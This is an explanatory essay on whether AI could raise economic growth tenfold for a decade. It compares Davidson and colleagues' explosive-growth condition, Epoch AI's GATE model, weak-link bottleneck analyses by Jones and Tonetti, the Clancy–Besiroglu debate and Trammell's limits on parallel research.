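With a β of 0.2, 0.2% more research effort eventually makes chips 1% better, and chips that are 1% better supply 1% more AI labour. If AI did 20% of chip research, that extra labour would raise research effort by 0.2%, just enough to make chips another 1% better. If AI did more than 20%, each round of improvement would be larger than the last, even if people still did all the work everywhere else.

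Software has a β of about 1, so the same 0.2% increase in effort makes it only 0.2% better. AI would have to do essentially all software research for that research alone to sustain the loop.

General research contributes less. With a β of 3.1, raising research effort by 0.2% raises productivity by 0.06%. People then build more capital, so output eventually rises by about 0.11% and can pay for a matching increase in computing. Even if AI did all general research, 1% more AI labour would lead to only another 0.53%.

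AI can also produce ordinary goods and services. If it does 20% of that work, 1% more AI labour raises output by 0.2% once people have built the extra equipment to go with it. The extra output pays for 0.2% more computing.

Adding these effects gives the condition in Davidson and colleagues' model. Each share is the fraction of tasks that AI does:

*share of production + share of software research + 5 × share of chip research + 0.53 × share of general research > 1*

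If the sum, which we can call the strength of the loop, is above 1, growth eventually becomes hyperbolic. Davidson and colleagues call this explosive growth, but it is a different requirement from growing at ten times the usual rate for ten years.

| Where AI does tasks | Weight | Share needed with no automation elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | about 1 | about 100% |
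| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| General research | 0.53 | not possible |
| All four equally | 7.53 | 13% |

Automation in different areas can also add up. If AI did half of software research and 10% of chip research, each would contribute 0.5, and the economy would reach the threshold of 1. Automating a task in chip research counts for five times as much as automating one in production and more than nine times as much as automating one in general research.

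The condition helps explain how ideas could multiply even though most fields have a poor record. General research can benefit for as long as chips and software keep making AI labour cheaper, so it doesn't have to sustain itself.

### A tenfold rise without an explosion

The condition determines whether growth becomes hyperbolic but not how soon. To estimate the timing, Davidson and colleagues simulated an economy that starts from recent trends in AI. The table compares their results with the strength of the loop in each case.

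| Tasks that AI does | Strength of loop | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% everywhere | 0.75 | Output stays finite but ends up doubling every year |
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | Output becomes infinite after about 16 years |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | Output becomes infinite after about 9 years |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | Output becomes infinite after about 6 years |

The last case is the fastest, even though its loop is weaker than the one with 20% automation everywhere. This is probably because software already improves much faster than the rest of the economy. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI system to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. At that rate, software becomes about three times as efficient every year.

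The first row matters most for a tenfold decade because it shows that, in this model, growth can rise by far more than tenfold without ideas setting off an unlimited acceleration. With AI doing 10% of tasks, the loop is too weak for growth to become hyperbolic, but output still ends up doubling every year. That 100% annual growth is more than 30 times the world's usual rate and more than three times the 30% threshold.

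A thirtyfold rise in growth from automating 10% of tasks seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' result that automating 8% would only double the economy's long-run growth rate.

The starting points probably explain the difference. When its strength is below 1, this loop can only amplify growth that comes from outside it, like the software loop when r is below 1. If slow population growth were the only outside source, automating 10% of tasks would roughly quadruple long-run growth. The simulation starts from much faster trends, such as the growth in the world's stock of AI computing, which has doubled every seven months since 2022. A yearly doubling of output probably depends on some of those trends continuing, so it is weaker evidence for a lasting change than it first appears.

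Long-run growth doubles at 8% automation and becomes hyperbolic at 13%, so at some level in between, growth must be steady at ten times its old rate. But that range is narrow, and with small errors in the weights, the same amount of automation could raise growth only modestly or make it hyperbolic.

Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a fast decade soon, either. Davidson and colleagues note that if the loop's strength is only slightly above 1, output may take many decades to become infinite, and growth could look fairly ordinary for much of that time.

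A very fast explosion has the opposite problem, because some limit would have to stop the acceleration within the six years. Whether growth then stayed above 20 or 30% for a full decade would depend on how high that limit was and how quickly growth slowed near it, and the explosion condition doesn't cover either.

### Chips and chess engines

Chip research accounts for two-thirds of the total weight in the condition, so the 13% threshold depends heavily on one industry's record. Bloom and colleagues' other estimate of β for chips, 0.3, would lower chip research's weight from 5 to 3.3.

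The record for software is much thinner. Davidson and colleagues based their estimate of software's returns, about 1, on chess-playing programs. One of these, Stockfish, has unusually good records of both the work that went into it and the resulting improvement. But chess has fixed rules and a clear measure of success, and finding better ways to train general AI systems may be harder or easier. Epoch AI cites estimates of the returns between 0.5 and 3 for various kinds of software.

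Changing one number at a time shows which results depend on it. The last column gives the loop's strength in the six-year scenario, where AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere.

| Assumption | Equal share needed for hyperbolic growth | Strength of loop in six-year scenario |
|---|---|---|
| As in the model | 13% | 1.33 |
| β for chips is 0.3 | 17% | 1.24 |
| β for chips is 1 | 28% | 1.13 |
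| Returns to software research are 0.5 | 14% | 0.83 |
| Returns to software research are 3 | 10% | 3.33 |

The 13% threshold would change little if software were much harder to improve, but it would more than double if chips became as hard to improve as software. In the six-year scenario, software matters most. Output there would never become infinite if software's returns were below about 0.67, a value well within the range of published estimates.

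All these returns also come from research by people. AI researchers might get more from the same effort, for instance by remembering every failed experiment. They might also get less, because thousands of copies of one system might have the same ideas. If the returns to AI research were half as high in all three fields, the equal share needed would rise from 13% to 23%, and the strength of the loop in the six-year scenario would fall to 0.69, well below the threshold.

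The simulations also use investment rates of 41% and 25%, which Davidson and colleagues inferred rather than observed. Epoch AI puts the world's current saving rate at about 27%, close to the lower figure but far below the higher one. The condition for hyperbolic growth doesn't include investment, so lower rates would delay that growth but not prevent it.

The simple condition also leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do, although Davidson and colleagues find that automating new tasks fast enough could offset them. They describe the six-year result as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation, and their Appendix C contains a slower version.

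The condition is therefore more informative than the dates. It gives plausible grounds for thinking that chip research deserves special attention and that partial automation could be enough. It gives much less reason to expect a singularity in six years, because that result depends on extrapolating the returns from chess programs to a technology thousands of times better than today's.

### GATE and the automation of work

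In *GATE* (2025), a growth model from Epoch AI, growth can rise tenfold in another way. Investment in chips and AI research makes more computing available, which lets AI do a larger share of human work. This raises output and pays for further investment.

GATE doesn't model general research, so the productivity of the wider economy stays the same, and AI affects output only by doing work that people would otherwise do. Spending on research can improve chips and software, but the model doesn't separately represent AI systems doing the researchers' jobs.

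| | Davidson and colleagues | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| General research | AI can speed it up | None |
| Share of tasks automated | Fixed in each simulation | Rises with computing |
| Tasks left to people | Don't limit the gains from AI in the simple version | Limit total output |
| Investment | Set by inferred rates | Chosen to give people the most benefit over time |

The share of tasks that AI can do depends mainly on the effective computing used to train the largest AI system, meaning computing adjusted for better software. By default, AI can do about 10% of tasks at first, and all of them once training uses about 60 billion times as much effective computing as the largest initial training run. The first several tenfold increases in effective computing automate no additional tasks. After that, each one automates about another 15% of tasks. Letting AI systems work on a problem for longer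 can replace some of the training.

An imaginary planner who knows all this in advance decides how much to spend on computing, research, ordinary capital and consumption. The planner prefers to consume sooner rather than later, but will give up a lot of consumption now because full automation would make everyone so much richer.

### Fast growth before full automation

When Epoch AI announced its *GATE* model (2025), it reported that growth in the model runs at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% while automation is under way, or up to about 60% a year. Most of the gains arrive over roughly a decade.

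In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) looked at how growth changes as AI takes over more work, and were surprised by how early it speeds up. With the default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it does 50% to 70%.

The model's production equation shows where this growth comes from. Suppose AI labour became unlimited for 30% of tasks and all the displaced workers moved to the other 70%. Each remaining task would have more workers, and the effective workforce would grow about 2.5-fold. Output would rise by the same proportion once people had built enough capital to match.

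If that change took five years, output would grow by about 20% a year, but if it took 30 years, by only 3%. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as its extent. By the same calculation, automating about half of all tasks in ten years could produce a decade of 20% growth, and automating about 64% could produce 30% growth. Neither would need better ideas outside AI, but both would need AI labour to become extremely plentiful and capital to keep up.

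Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles. Investors received only part of the benefit of their research and thought there was a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and workers who lost their jobs to AI never moved to other tasks. With all three obstacles, growth was 12% a year when AI did 40% of tasks, which is about four times the usual rate and well short of tenfold. Growth still passed 30% a year around the point where AI could do every task.

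The last obstacle is deliberately extreme, because many displaced workers would find other work. But GATE leaves out other obstacles, such as AI's need for robots to do physical tasks and the time firms take to adopt new technology. Potlogea and Ho note that critics have also called the model too cautious, because it has no general research and leaves little room for software alone to improve rapidly.

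### The $25 trillion problem

GATE's early growth depends on investment that nobody has made. The optimal AI investment in the model for 2025 was $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output, while its starting estimate of actual spending on computing was about $200 billion a year. When Potlogea and Ho assumed that investors were uncertain and received only part of the benefit, the initial investment was still about 15% of world output.

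The default simulation also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho called this extremely unlikely, and the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.4%.

They suggest that the world may be investing too little in AI, since people earn about $50 trillion a year for work that AI might eventually do. But they accept that investors may know of obstacles that the model leaves out. Either explanation would account for the gap, so we can't tell from the gap whether investors or the model are wrong.

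It also weakens the finding that growth passes 20% at 30% automation. In the model, AI automates the remaining tasks quickly because the planner invests so much in it. With less investment, AI could reach the same 30% more slowly, and growth at that point would be lower. The percentage of tasks automated is therefore not a reliable sign that a particular growth rate is near.

Potlogea and Ho think it is hard to justify being almost certain either that AI will produce explosive growth or that it won't, and give probabilities below 1% and above 99% as examples of overconfidence. The simulations support that much, but they leave a very wide range of reasonable estimates.

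### What changes GATE most

In Epoch AI's experience, four settings affect GATE's results most. Two of them, the training needed for full automation and how early partial automation begins, determine how much AI can do with a given amount of computing. The other two are the returns to research on chips and on software.

The training requirement is especially uncertain. Epoch AI bases its central estimate largely on comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and considers values from about 3,000 times lower to 30,000 times higher. Full automation could come many years earlier or later as a result, since it could take several fewer or more tenfold improvements in chips and software.

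GATE's default returns to research are 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for software. Both are above 1, so each field could in principle sustain accelerating progress if its research budget kept up. But a sudden increase in spending would help very little, because GATE sets λ, the exponent on research spending, at 0.14 to allow for duplicated work and for research becoming more expensive as people buy more of it. Doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10%. Making progress ten times faster immediately would take about 14 million times as much money.

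GATE also limits how far the two technologies can improve. By default, software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and chips can deliver at most 100,000 times as much computing per dollar. Progress slows as each technology nears its limit. The software limit is a rough guess, since Epoch AI considers any limit from 100 to a trillion times today's efficiency plausible.

In Davidson and colleagues' six-year scenario, such a limit would stop growth from accelerating, because the strength of the loop would fall from 1.33 to 0.33 once software could improve no further. Software efficiency would improve 10,000-fold in a little over eight years if it kept tripling every year, and sooner if the loop accelerated. With 20% automation everywhere, however, the strength would still be 1.31 without software, because most of it comes from chips. Growth could then keep accelerating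 until chips also approached their limits.

In GATE, growth tends to level off after full automation because it then comes mainly from building more machines. Epoch AI warns that the model's results are likely to be unreliable at this stage, which would also determine whether very fast growth lasts a decade.

*GATE* leaves out general research partly for practical reasons. Adding it would make growth hyperbolic under many settings, and the method that chooses the best investments can't easily handle infinite future consumption. Growth therefore levels off partly because of what *GATE* excludes. With general research included, growth might keep accelerating until energy, materials or heat stopped it.

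## How far do slow tasks hold back the rest?

A carmaker that makes twice as many engines can't sell twice as many cars until it also has twice as many wheels and seats. Growth from AI could run into the same problem, because total output also depends on the tasks that AI can't do. Economists call essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links", since they limit output no matter how much everything else improves. Davidson and colleagues' simple condition for hyperbolic growth leaves out weak links.

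### Half the tasks, twice the pace

In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones put weak links into a growth model with AI. Clancy explained a simple version of it in his debate with Besiroglu. Suppose that inventing new technology takes many tasks, all of them necessary, from developing theories to working out how to manufacture the result. Then suppose that machines take over half the tasks and finish them almost instantly.

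If machines take over half of the tasks and the people who used to do them stay idle, progress doesn't speed up, because the other half takes as long as before. If those people retrain and join the remaining tasks, each of those has twice as many workers and takes half the time, so the pace doubles at best. A tenfold pace requires machines to do 90% of the tasks.

The same model can explain why a century of automation hasn't sped up growth. Clancy assumed that ideas get harder to find, so every task needs 1% more hours each year. If machines also take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the freed workers provide just enough extra hours, and growth stays at 2%.

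Growth of 20% a year would upset this balance. If past progress, and not just the passage of time, makes ideas harder to find, each task would need about 2.5 times as many hours by the end of the decade. Machines would have to do 90% of the tasks at the start and 96% by the end.

### Infinite software, 2% richer

Clancy's example is extreme because extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 0 in Clancy's example. When σ is between 0 and 1, doing more of one task helps somewhat, but every task remains essential. When σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other.

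Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, asked what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. (This is Charles Jones again, with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti.) If those tasks now account for a share s of the value of output, then:

*new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so infinitely good software would raise output by 2% if σ is 0.5 and by 0.9% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also considered a much larger case, in which AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work. They assumed this work earns half of all labour income, or a third of output. Output would then rise by 50% if σ is 0.5, but by just under 20% if σ is 0.3.

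Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. Studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital give values between about 0.3 and 0.7, but firms in those studies could also change which tasks they automated. This makes substitution look easier than it would be between fixed tasks, so they treat the estimates as upper limits.

Spending on computers also suggests that σ is below 1. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in US private business fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If firms could easily substitute computing for other inputs, they would have used so much more of it that its share would have risen.

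A decade of 20% growth would raise output 6.2-fold. For infinitely productive machines alone to achieve this, they would have to take over tasks worth 84% of output if σ is 0.5, or 98.6% if σ is 0.3. People earn only about two-thirds of output, so by this formula even infinitely productive machines in every human job would not be enough.

### What if the displaced workers move?

The formula gives such small gains partly because it leaves displaced workers idle and adds no new capital. Over ten years, many of those workers would find other jobs, and people would build more equipment and buildings.

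Suppose AI takes over half of all human work, everyone it displaces moves to the other half, and capital grows in step with output. If σ is 0.3, removing half of the weak links raises output by about 35%. Each remaining task also has twice as many workers, which doubles that higher output. Together, these effects raise output 2.7-fold. In general, the exponent in the formula changes from σ ÷ (1 − σ) to 1 ÷ (1 − σ), and s becomes the share of human work that machines take over.

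In the cognitive-work example, output then rises 2.7-fold instead of by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3, and fourfold instead of by half if σ is 0.5. The next table shows how much automation a tenfold decade would require under each assumption.

| Rise in output over ten years | σ | Share of output, if workers and capital stay put | Share of human work, if workers move and capital grows |
|---|---|---|---|
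| 6.2-fold (20% a year) | 0.5 | 84% | 60% |
| 6.2-fold (20% a year) | 0.3 | 98.6% | 72% |
| 13.8-fold (30% a year) | 0.5 | 93% | 73% |
| 13.8-fold (30% a year) | 0.3 | 99.8% | 84% |

The truth probably lies between the last two columns. An accountant can't become an electrician overnight, and some people would retire instead. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by having displaced workers search for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030.

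Both columns assume that machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they take over and that the list of those tasks stays fixed. They therefore leave out the chance that very cheap software would help automate other tasks.

### Besiroglu's 75%

Besiroglu accepted that bottlenecks would slow growth but thought Clancy exaggerated them. He argued that output could rise 10- to 100-fold even if AI could never do more than three quarters of all tasks.

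Whether the formula supports him depends mostly on what happens to the displaced workers. If they stay idle, automating 75% of tasks raises output only fourfold with a σ of 0.5, and 1.8-fold with a σ of 0.3. If they move to the remaining tasks and capital keeps up, output rises 16-fold with a σ of 0.5, and 7.2-fold with a σ of 0.3. In that case, a tenfold rise requires a σ of about 0.4, which is plausible. A 100-fold rise requires about 0.7, the top of the range from studies of capital and labour.

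Besiroglu also guessed, conservatively in his view, that ten times as many digital workers would have the same effect as doubling the number of people. With a σ of 0.5, that many digital workers would roughly triple output even if the displaced workers stayed idle. With a σ of 0.3, output would rise 1.8-fold, and no number of digital workers could double it unless some of the displaced workers moved to other tasks.

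The speed of automation matters too. A 16-fold rise can produce growth of 20% a year only if it takes 15 years or less, and a 7.2-fold rise only if it takes 11 years or less. A 16-fold rise over 30 years would average less than 10% a year, though Besiroglu thought explosive growth was likely even if automation took decades.

He told Clancy that the argument from bottlenecks works only if "on the order of 25% or more" of tasks stay out of AI's reach, which is roughly right. By the table's figures, for the rise to stay below 6.2-fold, people would have to keep more than 28% of today's human work if σ is 0.3, and more than 40% if σ is 0.5.

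### Bottlenecks inside research

Aghion's co-author Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applied the same reasoning to laboratories. He asked how much faster, on the same budget, a field would progress if AI did more of its research tasks or did them better. He let laboratories spend the savings on the remaining tasks.

About a third of research spending goes to equipment, buildings and other things besides people. If σ is 0.5 and machines become infinitely good at everything they already do in research, progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast. If AI can do just half of those tasks, because the rest need microscopes or particle accelerators, progress becomes 1.44 times as fast.

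Taking over more of the researchers' own tasks helps much more. Progress is four times as fast if infinitely good AI does a quarter of them, and 225 times as fast if it does 90%. AI has to do at least about half of today's human research tasks to make progress ten times as fast.

Once AI does more than that, it no longer has to be infinitely productive. If it does 60% of human tasks, it needs to be about 100 times as productive as today's research machines. If it does 80%, 10 times is enough. A laboratory in this position would gain more from an AI that could handle one more kind of task than from one that was even better at the tasks it already did.

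The share of human research tasks that AI would have to do depends on how strong the bottlenecks are, and a lower σ means stronger bottlenecks. For a tenfold speed-up, infinitely good AI would have to do 70% of the tasks if σ were 0.3, but only 30% if σ were two-thirds.

The best direct evidence comes from a 2019 study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated σ for each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. σ was below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the typical one. But the study compared teams made up of different people, so it didn't test what happens when a machine takes over some of the work.

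Benjamin Jones also gives an example from his own field. Analysing economic data routinely involves inverting a large matrix, which would take him a lifetime by hand but takes his computer a minute. Computers have not sped up what economists learn about the economy by nearly as much, because economists still have to choose a question, get the data and work out what the result means.

These are only the initial speed-ups. If ideas get harder to find, AI has to take over more tasks just to keep the new pace. Suppose the research budget is constant, nobody duplicates work and σ is 0.5. To keep total factor productivity (TFP) growing at 10% instead of 1% for a decade, infinitely good AI would have to do about 71% of human research tasks by the end of the decade if β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 1, and 90% if β is 3.1.

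Benjamin Jones expects AI to speed up some fields much more than others. In mathematics and software design, nearly all of the work is thinking, so AI could speed up progress enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments. The economy combines the results of all these fields. If their products are also hard to substitute for one another, slow fields hold back the whole economy, just as slow tasks hold back a field. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

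### Seventy-three years of automation

The past pace of automation gives some idea of what would have to change. Official statistics don't record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used an AI tool, ChatGPT's Deep Research. For each industry, it listed a hundred or more essential tasks that people could do in principle, then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade.

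By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did. The rate was highest in computer manufacturing, at 4.2%.

A firm usually switches from a worker to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, at least 87% of the TFP growth since then would not have happened.

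Automation's share of TFP growth varies a lot with the starting year and the industry. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1987, TFP growth would have been 20% lower in computer manufacturing and 57% lower in carmaking. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

Jones and Tonetti call their use of the AI tool a "heroic measurement". If machines actually took over tasks half as fast as the tool reported, the gap would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The results also depend on σ. With a σ of 0.5, stopping automation in 1950 would have removed 134% of TFP growth, so productivity would have fallen for seventy years. That is hard to believe, so either σ is lower than 0.5 or the tool overstated how much machines took over.

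If we take the figures at face value, the share of tasks left to people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, a decline of 72%. If σ is 0.3, a decade of 20% growth would require machines to take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks in ten years rather than 73.

### Growth could explode, but slowly

Jones and Tonetti also used their estimates to run two simulations of the future, which differ in how quickly machines improve. In their model, ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

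In the first case, machines everywhere keep improving at the average rate for US business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than without any acceleration.

This simulation's results look almost the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or 3% of tasks always need people. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls towards 0.5% a year in the second, because output can grow only as fast as people improve at the tasks that still need them. Economic data from the coming decades might therefore give little warning of which path the economy is on.

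In a middle case, the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Growth would then eventually settle at 19% a year, almost ten times its usual rate. That figure assumes population growth of 1% a year and feedback with a strength of 0.95, just short of the 1 at which growth would become hyperbolic. With a strength of 0.9, growth would settle at only 9%. Either way, the economy would take far too long to reach these rates for this to be a forecast of a decade of growth at ten times the usual rate this century.

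In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones presented newer results in his May 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The first simulation has hardly changed. In the second, which he now calls "Moore's Law everywhere", growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to a reader who discussed the updated paper on the blog Bayesian Investor. The updated paper also uses a lower σ of 0.2.

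The slides show income at 3.2 times its old trend at one date and 23.5 times at a later one. If those dates are 2040 and 2050, as the chart's spacing suggests, income per person rises about ninefold over that decade, or roughly 25% a year. Even a model that economists built around weak links can therefore produce a decade of growth at ten times the usual rate within 25 years.

One of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations depends on a very strong assumption, that productivity in work such as construction and nursing will grow as fast as it has in computer manufacturing. Since the 1980s, productivity in computer manufacturing has grown about ten times as fast as in private business as a whole. Under this assumption, economic growth starts at more than 4% a year, twice the usual rate. Jones and Tonetti regard their two simulations as extremes and expect the future to be some mixture of them.

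### Could automation go seven times faster?

In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, growth in income per person is roughly the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, as long as workers' share of income stays about the same. For income to grow 20% a year, machines would have to take over 12% of the remaining human tasks each year if σ is 0.3, or 9% if σ is 0.5. The 12% rate is seven times the past rate and almost three times the rate in computer manufacturing.

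In the model of Davidson and colleagues, the speed of automation also determines whether bottlenecks prevent hyperbolic growth. Raising growth tenfold for a decade does not require hyperbolic growth. If machines took over a constant 12% of the remaining tasks each year, growth would stay near 20%.

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly argue that the past is a poor guide to this rate. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that nothing in their model is specific to AI, and that numbers estimated from past decades, such as how efficiently researchers work and how much they can build on earlier ideas, may change as AI improves. The same may be true of σ, since economists estimated it while machines were taking over tasks slowly. Firms never needed ways around a scarce task when everything else was expensive too, but they might find them once the rest is cheap.

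The essay also notes that in the model, each new idea improves machines at every task. In reality, companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Besiroglu likewise argued that if AI made office work cheap, manufacturing and construction would become relatively expensive, and investors would earn the most by automating those.

But the past automation rate already reflects this incentive, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate has slowed slightly since 2000. The ability to act on the incentive could change, however. The essay suggests adding to the model digital workers whose number would grow with investment instead of population. These workers would remove the main constraint on growth, but only if they could do the tasks that now slow it.

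The blog Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. That seems too strong, because energy or materials could become the weak links, and σ would still determine how much they limited output. But machines can increase the energy supply much faster than the human workforce can grow.

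Much of the evidence for such rapid automation comes from computer work. Bayesian Investor relies on the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, and assumes the trend will carry over to physical work. Without capable robots, automation would stop well short of what raising growth tenfold for a decade requires. If AI took over the 30% or so of American jobs that people could do remotely, output would rise 1.7-fold with a σ of 0.3 and twofold with a σ of 0.5, even if all the displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs. Spread over ten years, that is growth of 5 to 7% a year.

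Jones's slides include two examples of how long the last tasks can take. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job. But in both examples the machines could at first do only one narrow thing, so they may be a poor guide to AI that can learn almost any task.

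### Licences, live music and arms races

Machines might also be able to do a task but not be allowed to, or people might not want them to. Clancy listed many such obstacles. He thought no single one would prevent explosive growth, but that together they probably would.

Many of the obstacles are legal. In the United States, a new drug needs clinical trials, a new building usually needs planning permission, and a carmaker usually has to sell through a dealer. Doctors, lawyers, accountants, plumbers and beauticians need licences. Clancy expected governments to adapt these rules to AI eventually, but only at the speed of democratic politics. They might also add new rules for AI.

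Besiroglu agreed that regulation could hold growth back and noted that it had arguably slowed nuclear power. But he thought AI would be harder to restrain, because the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and governments would need extraordinary surveillance to stop people from building one. He also thought the potential gains were so large that companies and governments would find ways around the rules.

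Cheap training makes AI hard to ban, but it does little to get around licensing laws. Somebody with a powerful AI at home still can't legally prescribe drugs or approve a bridge. For licensing, Besiroglu's case depends on enormous profits creating political pressure to change the law. He also suggested that AI could weaken democracy, because workers would lose their bargaining power and the owners of AI could automate the suppression of protests. Clancy replied that this assumes AI is already very powerful. If other bottlenecks kept it weaker, the profits would be smaller and so would the political pressure.

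Some customers may prefer people to AI. Audiences still go to concerts and plays, although they can watch recordings of the best performances at home. Many students prefer to learn in a classroom, and voters may insist on human judges and politicians. Besiroglu gave no specific answer to this point, but he doubted that people would always find a convenient set of tasks that AI couldn't do.

A small amount of protected work would not prevent growth from being ten times faster for a decade. If people kept 5% of today's human work and machines became infinitely good at the rest, output could still rise about 70-fold with a σ of 0.3. Growth would eventually slow, but only long after output had passed the 6.2-fold rise that such a decade requires. To keep output below that level, preferences and licences would have to protect roughly 28 to 40% of human work.

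Other jobs may be hard to learn from data. Much of what a skilled worker knows has never been written down, so Clancy thought a robot might need to learn on the job as slowly as a human apprentice. But a company could copy what one robot had learned to all the others, so the delay would occur once per job rather than once per worker. Slow tests, such as clinical trials, could similarly delay research.

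Clancy also worried about contests in which one side's gain is another's loss. Rival advertisers, political parties and companies in patent disputes could all use AI against each other without any overall benefit. Besiroglu didn't address this. The contests would waste mostly AI labour, which would matter less if that labour became very plentiful. They would do more harm if they also kept people away from tasks that only people could do.

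Even without such waste, the sectors that AI transforms would make up a shrinking share of spending as their products became cheaper. Suppose productivity grows 10% a year in half the economy and 1% in the other half, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between their products is 0.5. Overall productivity growth is 5.5% at first. Ten years later, the faster-growing half accounts for 39% of spending, and overall growth has fallen to 4.5%.

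Temporary obstacles can also keep growth from rising tenfold for a decade. If rules and habits stretched a 7.2-fold rise in output from 11 years to 30, people would end up just as rich, but growth would average less than 7% a year. Clancy thought something like this was likely.

Besiroglu thought such delays could instead make growth more sudden. AI would keep improving at the tasks it already did, but much of the benefit would arrive only when machines took over the tasks holding growth back. The formula partly supports him, because the gain depends on what fraction of the remaining human work machines take over. With a σ of 0.3, a decade of 20% growth starting today would require machines to take over 72 of every 100 tasks people now do. If they had already taken over 75 of those 100, another 18 would be enough for the same growth.

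## How quickly can one discovery lead to the next?

Even if machines could do every research task, some tasks would still have to wait for others. Suppose a food chemist bakes one test loaf a day for a year and chooses each recipe after tasting the previous loaf. A million chemists could bake a million different loaves on the first night and learn a lot from them. But the dough would still take all night to rise, so they couldn't use what they learned until the second night.

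Many chemists working at once can save some of that time by testing later recipes before the earlier results are in. If each day's loaf settles one yes-or-no choice about the recipe, two days of choices lead to one of four recipes, and the chemists could bake all four at once. Twenty days of choices lead to one of about a million recipes, so a million chemists could do almost three weeks of work in one night. They couldn't do a year's work that way, because it would take a 110-digit number of loaves.

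The chemists would need far fewer loaves if the choices didn't affect one another. If the best amount of salt is the same for every flour, they can test salt and flour separately on the same night. They can test twenty such choices with only 21 loaves, one standard loaf and one for each change. The time saved by adding researchers therefore depends on how often one result changes what is worth trying next.

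### A ceiling on useful effort

The idea production function sets no limit on the speed of research. When its exponent λ is below 1, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but enough of them can still achieve any speed. Making a year's progress in a minute takes 526,000 times as much research effort if λ is 1, and 276 billion times as much if λ is 0.5.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. He gives the example of a team trying to make a factory produce robots more quickly or cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

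In his model, useful effort depends on whichever of two things is scarcer:

*useful effort = the smaller of (raw effort) and (the most effort that current technology can use at once)*

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Suppose the factory can keep at most 1,000 engineers usefully busy, so that hiring another 4,000 would achieve nothing. An accurate computer simulation of the production line would let engineers test many changes at the same time, which might raise that limit to 10,000.

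Ordinary production has no such ceiling, because people can copy a working factory. But a second team that repeats the first team's research adds almost nothing. So the limit Trammell argues for applies to research, and it wouldn't stop factories from building more factories with existing methods.

### How fast the ceiling rises

Trammell thinks that in the past, people usually ran short of researchers before they ran short of ways to organise them. If so, we can learn little about the ceiling from estimates based on past growth. Automation could make the ceiling matter much more, because the number of AI researchers could grow far faster than the number of human researchers ever did.

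If the ceiling rises at least as fast as raw effort, the usual models still hold. If it rises more slowly than raw effort but faster than technology, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but won't keep raising it.

The table gives figures for these cases. Each time technology doubles, AI labour rises fourfold, because software and chips have both become twice as good. The next doubling takes twice as much work (a β of 1). The ceiling already limits research at the start.

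| Rise in the ceiling each time technology doubles | Length of each doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 years | Infinite after 2 years |
| 3 times | 1, 0.67, 0.44, 0.30 years | Infinite after 3 years |
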